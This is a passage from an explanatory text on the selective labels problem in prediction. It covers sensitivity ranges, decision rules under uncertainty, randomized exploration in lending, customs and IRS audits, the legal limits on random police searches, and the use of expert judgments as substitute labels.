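The model that looked best on accepted applicants was the worst of the three on all applicants when Γ was 1. Boosted trees did best, and they were certain to beat the other two models when Γ was 2 but not when it was 3. A low tail loss doesn't by itself show that a forecast is useful. In the last row, a useless forecast of 50% for everyone has the lowest tail loss because it can never be off by more than 50 percentage points.

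These ranges depend on extrapolation as well as Γ. LendingClub lent to nobody with a credit score below 660, so Mansouri had to extend a model of accepted applicants' defaults to that group. About three-quarters of all applicants had an estimated chance of a loan below 2%. The theorem behind the ranges requires overlap, so its guarantee doesn't cover this use.

A second test used only the 53,367 loans, whose outcomes were known. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that corresponded to a Γ of 3, and repeated this 20 times. When he assumed the correct Γ, the estimated ranges contained the true tail loss in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the size of the tail. After he widened the ranges to allow for sampling error, they contained it in 19 or 20 trials. When he assumed a Γ below 2, the ranges without this widening never contained it.

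Assuming the correct Γ also meant that the method could rank fewer pairs of models. With Γ at 1, it ranked all 120 pairs and got 16 wrong. With Γ at 3, it made no mistakes but ranked only 37 pairs.

### Choosing Γ

In the LendingClub test, Mansouri knew the right Γ because he had created the missing data. Real records fit any sufficiently large Γ equally well, so they can at most rule out small values. Officers A and B, who make comparable stops, had hit rates of 16% and 20%. If outcomes were missing at random for both officers, each hit rate would equal the true rate among everyone stopped, and the two would match. They differ, so Γ must exceed 1, and under the marginal sensitivity model it must be at least 1.2.

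A Γ from one study also can't be carried over to another, because studies define Γ differently. In the thousand stops, a Γ of 2 gives a range of 24% to 64% under the marginal sensitivity model. The range is 24% to 72% if Γ = 2 means that unsearched people carry contraband between half and twice as often as searched people, and 28% to 54% under the odds rule in *Hidden Tails*.

One way to choose Γ is to ask people with experience. In Mansouri's example, the observed rate is 10% and an expert believes the hidden rate is between 5% and 20%, which implies a Γ of 2.25. In the thousand stops, suppose veteran officers put the rate among unsearched people at 5% to 20%. The same formula gives a Γ of 12.7, which would allow a rate among unsearched people as high as 89%, far above the officers' estimate. Using their range directly would be better, and it puts the rate for everyone between 12% and 24%.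 Γ is more useful when there are too many kinds of people to ask about one by one, although a single value then has to be large enough for all of them.

An analyst can also use a recorded feature to gauge how much unrecorded information might matter. For example, the analyst can hide the reason for the stop and measure how much the estimated odds of a search change. This comparison is informative only if the unrecorded information matters no more than the hidden feature, and an officer's impression of a driver may well matter more.

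The breakdown value is the smallest Γ that would overturn a conclusion, so it can be reported without choosing Γ in advance. For the Australian credit score, the finding of an income gap in the score's error could be overturned only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. That is easy to believe of people a bank turned down, so the finding is not secure.

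### When the range includes the search threshold

Suppose a department searches people whose risk is at least 20%, and a group's risk is known only to lie between 8% and 40%. A cautious department might choose the action with the better worst case, but which action that is depends on how it weighs gains and losses.

In Rambachan and Roth's model, a find counts as a gain of 1 and each search as a loss of 0.2. Searching could then lose 0.12 per person, if the true rate is 8%, while not searching loses nothing, so a department guarding against the worst case should not search. If it instead counts a search that finds nothing as a loss of 0.2 and a missed carrier as a loss of 0.8, searching loses at most 0.18 per person and not searching loses up to 0.32, so it should search. When the department knows the true rate, both ways of counting lead it to search if that rate is above 20%.

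Rambachan and colleagues derive a worst-case rule that also counts losses from inaction. With the losses above, the rule compares the threshold with a weighted average of the two limits, here 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 40%, or about 34%.

Another rule, minimax regret, minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the decision that would have been best in hindsight. Searching could be worse than not searching by up to 0.12 per person, and not searching could be worse by up to 0.20, so the rule favors a search. The answer is the same under both ways of counting because it depends only on whether the middle of the range, 24%, is above the threshold.

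For police searches, there is a good case for a stricter rule requiring the lower limit to reach the threshold. The upper limit of 40% is high largely because officers have searched few people with these features. A department that acted on the upper limit would be searching people because it knew little about others like them. Under the stricter rule, the score alone would never justify a search in this group, though officers could still act on what they see. But if officers stopped searching this group altogether, its range would widen to 0–100% as the old records went out of date.

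## Collecting the missing labels

A department that doubts the assumptions behind every correction can collect the missing outcomes by searching some people at random. If a lottery decides whom officers search, the decision can't depend on anything an officer noticed, so outcomes are missing at random by design. Overlap also holds, because everyone in the lottery could be searched.

### What a random sample costs

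Suppose a department draws 400 people by lottery from everyone it stops, and 12% of them carry contraband, as in the original thousand stops. Officers will find it on about 48. The standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 9% and 15%, far below the officer's 40% hit rate.

The lottery also means searching about 352 people who have nothing. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 searches, and about 1,408 of the people searched would have nothing. A department would need about 20,000 searches to get a standard error of 1.6 points for each of 50 combinations of age and place.

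It can avoid much of this burden by leaving the officer's usual searches in place and drawing only from the people she lets go. In the thousand stops, it would search 100 of the 800 unsearched people at random and find contraband on about 5. That implies 40 carriers among the 800. Adding the 80 she found herself makes 120 in the thousand, or 12% again. The standard error for these thousand people is still 1.6 points, but the extra searches fall on 95 innocent people. The officer has to commit to her decision before she learns the result of the draw, or the draw may influence it.

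Randomly searching one in a thousand of the people whom California's officers stopped in 2025 but did not search or frisk would add about 4,870 searches, less than 1% of the searches and frisks officers carried out that year. If 5% of these people carried contraband, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But an agency with 10,000 such stops would get only ten random searches and learn almost nothing about its own area.

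### Keeping a share for exploration

Few agencies would give up targeting altogether, so most designs combine it with random inspections. The simplest chooses a fixed share of inspections at random. Customs offices typically inspect 1% to 5% of imported goods, and many include a small random sample to learn about new kinds of fraud.

Pakistan's customs software sorts shipments into red, yellow and green channels, which determine how closely officers check them. The AEA RCT Registry's *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* describes a trial that compares an old and a new version of the software. Both versions score each shipment, and the trial sends a stratified random sample to the red channel to find out which are actually risky. Without that sample, officers would learn little about shipments that both versions rate as safe.

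A random share also helps an agency that only wants a better rule. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that a strict threshold can stay wrong however often an agency retrains its model. Many learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, and a lender never sees the errors it makes by rejecting applicants who would have repaid. In a simulation based on American credit scores, the lender needed 70% of its loans to be repaid. If it started by approving only applicants above a cutoff of 650 or higher, the rule it learned was essentially useless, however much repayment data it collected.

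One solution is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of person some chance of the decision that reveals the outcome. An agency could select cases at random or take every nth case. Because the agency sets these chances itself, it knows the correct weight for each outcome and doesn't need to estimate a propensity.

One version, the semi-logistic policy, would in police terms search everyone whose score a is at least 0 and search people below that line with probability

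1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

The chance of a search is 50% for someone just below the line, 12% for someone at −2, and 2% for someone at −4.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested such policies on records of people in Broward County, Florida, whom the county had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The simulated agency saw rearrest outcomes only for the people it released. A strict threshold did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds of retraining, the exploring policies had done better in total, including the early rounds. Their release rates also differed less between white people and everyone else. But the simulation treated the Broward records as the complete truth, and Kilbertus and colleagues note that those records probably suffer from selective labels too.

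### When to stop exploring

An agency also has to decide how long to keep paying to learn about a group. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, solves this for people who all have the same recorded features. Wei's example is lending, but the same calculation works for searches. Let a find be worth 1 and a search cost c. After n searches with a hit rate of p (counting any prior guess as a few extra searches), the value of being able to continue is

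V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[p × V(n+1, p₊) + (1 − p) × V(n+1, p₋)]}.

Here p₊ is the updated hit rate after a find, p₋ is the updated hit rate after a search that finds nothing, and γ, just below 1, is the discount factor for future payoffs. The department should search whenever the second expression inside the braces is positive. This can happen even if p is below c, because a search also provides information that improves later decisions.

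For example, suppose finding contraband is worth 1, each search imposes a burden of 0.2, and a group's contraband rate is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. The average rate is 17.5%, so a department that considered only the next search would never start. Now suppose the department searches 20 people and continues only if it finds contraband on at least four. It will stop 98% of the time if the rate is 5% and continue 89% of the time if the rate is 30%. The 20 trial searches lose 0.5 on average, but the expected gain from the next 100 people is about 4.3, including the chance that the department stops after the trial.

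Wei proves that the hit rate needed to continue searching rises toward c as outcomes accumulate, so the department should be most willing to search the people it knows least about. If early results are poor enough, it should stop for good. This is sometimes a mistake, as in 11% of the cases above where the rate is 30%. If the department cares only about its average result over an unlimited future, early losses don't count, and the best policy always leaves some chance of a search.

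*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends this to people with different features. With only a few combinations of features, the best policy runs a separate version of the rule for each. With richer data, a prediction model estimates the rate, and refitting the model on resampled data shows how uncertain that estimate is. On lending and criminal justice records, these policies achieved higher utility than the alternatives.

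Insurers face the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can lead an insurer to learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. A claim with a 30% prediction would be six times as likely to be investigated as one with a 5% prediction. In simulations the insurer learned the correct signs over time, though no one has yet proved that it always will.

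An agency that only wants to evaluate an existing model can choose which missing outcomes to collect with that goal alone in mind. *Hidden Tails* ranks missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the range of possible values for the model's tail risk per unit of cost, and shows that collecting them in that order is optimal for this purpose.

### The tax audit experiment

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both random and targeted audits. Its National Research Program audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, drawn at random within income and credit categories, and checks them almost line by line. Its operational audits target returns that look likely to yield money. The IRS chooses many of these with the Discriminant Function (DIF) score, based on a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method for separating two groups. It fits the score only on research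 audits. This avoids selective labels but leaves out the operational audits, which produce most of what its auditors find.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one audit program could both maximize revenue and estimate underpayment across the population. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, so they knew the outcome for every return. Each year, a simulated strategy chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, then estimated the average underpayment across the full set. Audit results arrived a year late, so every strategy started with two years of random audits.

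| Strategy | Money recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with a tenth of audits random | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random tenth only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
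| All audits random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The bias is the average error over 20 simulated runs, and the spread is how much the estimate varied between runs. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the bias by a factor of more than 2.5. It also reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error. If the official estimate of unpaid tax, about $441 billion a year, had a bias of 16.4%, the error would be about $72 billion.

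Henderson and colleagues developed Adaptive Bin Sampling, which sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, gives riskier bins a higher chance of an audit, and weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. In theory this makes the estimate unbiased, but in any single run it could be far off. The method's typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 19% for pure targeting, 15% for all-random audits and 10% for the mix in which a tenth of audits were random. The team still rejects the mix for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias is small, and unbiased estimates are a policy priority for the IRS. Random errors also tend to cancel out over the years, while a bias does not.

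The comparison with the current system is weaker. Henderson and colleagues used a plain linear discriminant model as a rough stand-in for the DIF score, and their random forest models clearly outperformed it. But the stand-in left out other measures and policy goals that the real score reflects.

Critics say random audits burden honest taxpayers. In the simulation, a year of 600 random audits reached about 100 more people who owed little or nothing than a year of targeted audits. Such audits can seem unfair and may make people less willing to comply later.

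The research audits have since helped show who is most affected by the targeted ones. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers, although it does not consider race when choosing returns. Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns from this group. Selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Selecting returns to minimize the share of audits that found nothing, which seems better for honest taxpayers, tended to raise those rates.

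### Where the law permits random searches

American police on patrol generally can't choose people to search at random. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer needs reasonable suspicion about a particular person to stop them, and reason to think they are armed to frisk them. Searching a car without a warrant or consent usually requires probable cause, a higher standard. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled against stopping drivers at random to check their licenses.

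Checkpoints are a narrow exception. The Court has upheld sobriety checkpoints, where police stop cars according to a fixed rule. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. A checkpoint set up to collect training data for a contraband model would probably fail for the same reason. Even a lawful checkpoint justifies only a brief stop, and police need further grounds to open the trunk.

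At the border, customs officers can carry out routine searches of vehicles and luggage without suspicion, so they can choose some at random. Border Patrol agents on roving patrol inland need reasonable suspicion to stop a car and probable cause or consent to search it. The IRS needs no suspicion to audit a return. Agencies can therefore legally collect random samples mainly from travelers, goods and taxpayers, and researchers can learn little from these samples about drivers in Nashville or pedestrians in New York.

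Police could collect some of the missing labels by choosing at random which stopped drivers to ask for consent to a search, at least in states that do not require suspicion before asking. But the drivers who agree would themselves be a selected group.

A better option is a lottery among people whom officers already have legal grounds to search. If officers have probable cause in 300 stops but time for only 150 searches, choosing the 150 at random would give an unbiased estimate of the contraband rate for all 300. It would not show how often drivers outside those 300 carry contraband, but a model that only ranks lawful searches doesn't need that information. The method depends on officers applying the legal standard consistently, and an officer who sees probable cause more readily in one group would reintroduce selection bias.

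### Searching people for the sake of data

If random searches were legal, one argument for accepting them would be that targeted searches also fall mostly on innocent people. In California, at least 70% of full searches find nothing. Bad data can lead police to search even more innocent people. In the example of a thousand stops, a department that believed the 40% prediction and searched everyone would search 880 innocent people, 760 more than the officer did. A hundred random searches, 95 of them of innocent people, would have exposed the error. Random selection also spreads the burden across everyone police stop, whereas the existing data come mainly from the people officers suspect most.

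But the people in the lottery have given no grounds for suspicion, can't refuse, and get nothing in return. Medical researchers normally need consent before they expose someone to a procedure for research. A search can be humiliating, and can turn violent. A lottery among stopped drivers would also fall hardest on the groups police stop most. A policy like Wei's would concentrate searches on the people the department knows least about.

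Exploration in lending differs from exploration in policing because the extra decisions are favorable. A bank that explores lends to people it would have refused, although some of them will default and damage their credit. A court that explored would release people it would have jailed, which benefits them but puts others at risk. A police department that explored would search people it would have let go, which burdens them. Kilbertus and colleagues describe complete randomization as unacceptable or unethical in practice, giving the example of releasing defendants by coin flip, and call for a wider discussion of chance in criminal justice.

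Whether random inspections are justified therefore depends on how intrusive they are. Inspecting a small random share of shipping containers or tax returns is easy to defend, because the intrusion is modest and the data benefit everyone who pays tax. For body searches on the street, the legal requirement of suspicion seems right even where the data would be valuable, because it protects people from being searched for somebody else's purposes.

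### Asking experts instead

Agencies that can't collect an outcome can ask experts for it. The method from De-Arteaga and colleagues described earlier uses the experts' decision as the label wherever they nearly always agree, but it has to estimate agreement because usually only one expert has judged each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* trains a model to predict the experts' decisions and keeps the cases where the model predicts one decision with at least 95% confidence. It then gives each expert's past cases slightly more weight in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. If one or two experts account for most of the change, the method does not count the case as agreement, because the confidence may reflect those experts' habits.

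The researchers tested this on emergency-room records with 20 simulated triage experts. Every outcome was recorded, but the label, hospitalization, missed some patients who needed priority because they were over 65 or in severe pain. A model trained on hospitalization alone had an AUC of about 0.80 for identifying patients in need. Adding the experts' decisions where they agreed raised the AUC to 0.86. This happened even when the experts were wrong about other patients so often that a model trained only on their decisions did worse than guessing.

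They then made the experts biased against women:

| Experts' bias | AUC, outcomes only | AUC, with expert agreement | Change in the gap between women's and men's selection rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 | −10 points |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 | −19 points |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 | −21 points |
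| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 | −59 points |

The method withstood biases that were inconsistent or limited to some experts, because those cases did not count as agreement. It failed when every expert made the same mistake every time. The last column shows the researchers' proposed warning sign, which can be calculated without knowing anyone's true need. But it also moved by 10 to 21 points in the cases where the method did no harm, so only a very large change is informative. Even then, someone who knows the field has to judge whether bias is the likely cause.

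Police searches are a poor fit for this method because officers rarely search. In North Carolina, they searched 4.1% of stopped drivers, so most kinds of drivers would have less than a 5% chance of being searched, and the method would label them as carrying nothing. Officers let most of those drivers go without forming a firm view about contraband, so their agreement not to search reflects how rarely they search anyone. A model trained on these labels would bring back disparate censorship.

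The alternative is to ask experts for a probability in each case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* does this for patients who were still unresponsive after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of the 2,497 patients, nobody knows whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors withdrew life support or because another condition, such as organ failure, killed them first. Three to five clinicians reviewed a summary of each of these patients and chose one of seven ranges for the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

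The researchers trained neural networks on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, and trained some of the networks to also match the clinicians' average estimate for the remaining patients.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from clinicians' estimates, unknown outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
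| Some weight on clinicians' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on clinicians' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models would look equivalent to a developer who saw only the first column. The model trained on known outcomes predicted far better chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes were unknown than the clinicians did. The two models trained to match the clinicians came much closer to the clinicians' estimates but were much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for everyone would give an average squared error of about 0.218, slightly better than the middle model and much better than the last one. The two models also gave extra weight to patients who did not recover, which explains part of their lower accuracy.

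The last column measures agreement, not accuracy. The reviewers may be right that most of these patients had little chance, since doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest. But the reviewers share the treating doctors' training and experience, which includes many patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment. If the profession is too pessimistic, its decisions cause deaths that seem to confirm the pessimism, and asking more clinicians won't reveal the error.

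As a partial check, the clinicians could also rate patients whose outcomes are known, without being told those outcomes. A police department could do the same by showing officers body-camera videos that end just before a search and comparing their guesses with the results. That would show whether officers can predict what a search will find among the people they search. If no officer ever searches drivers over 70, there would be no videos to test their beliefs about those drivers.
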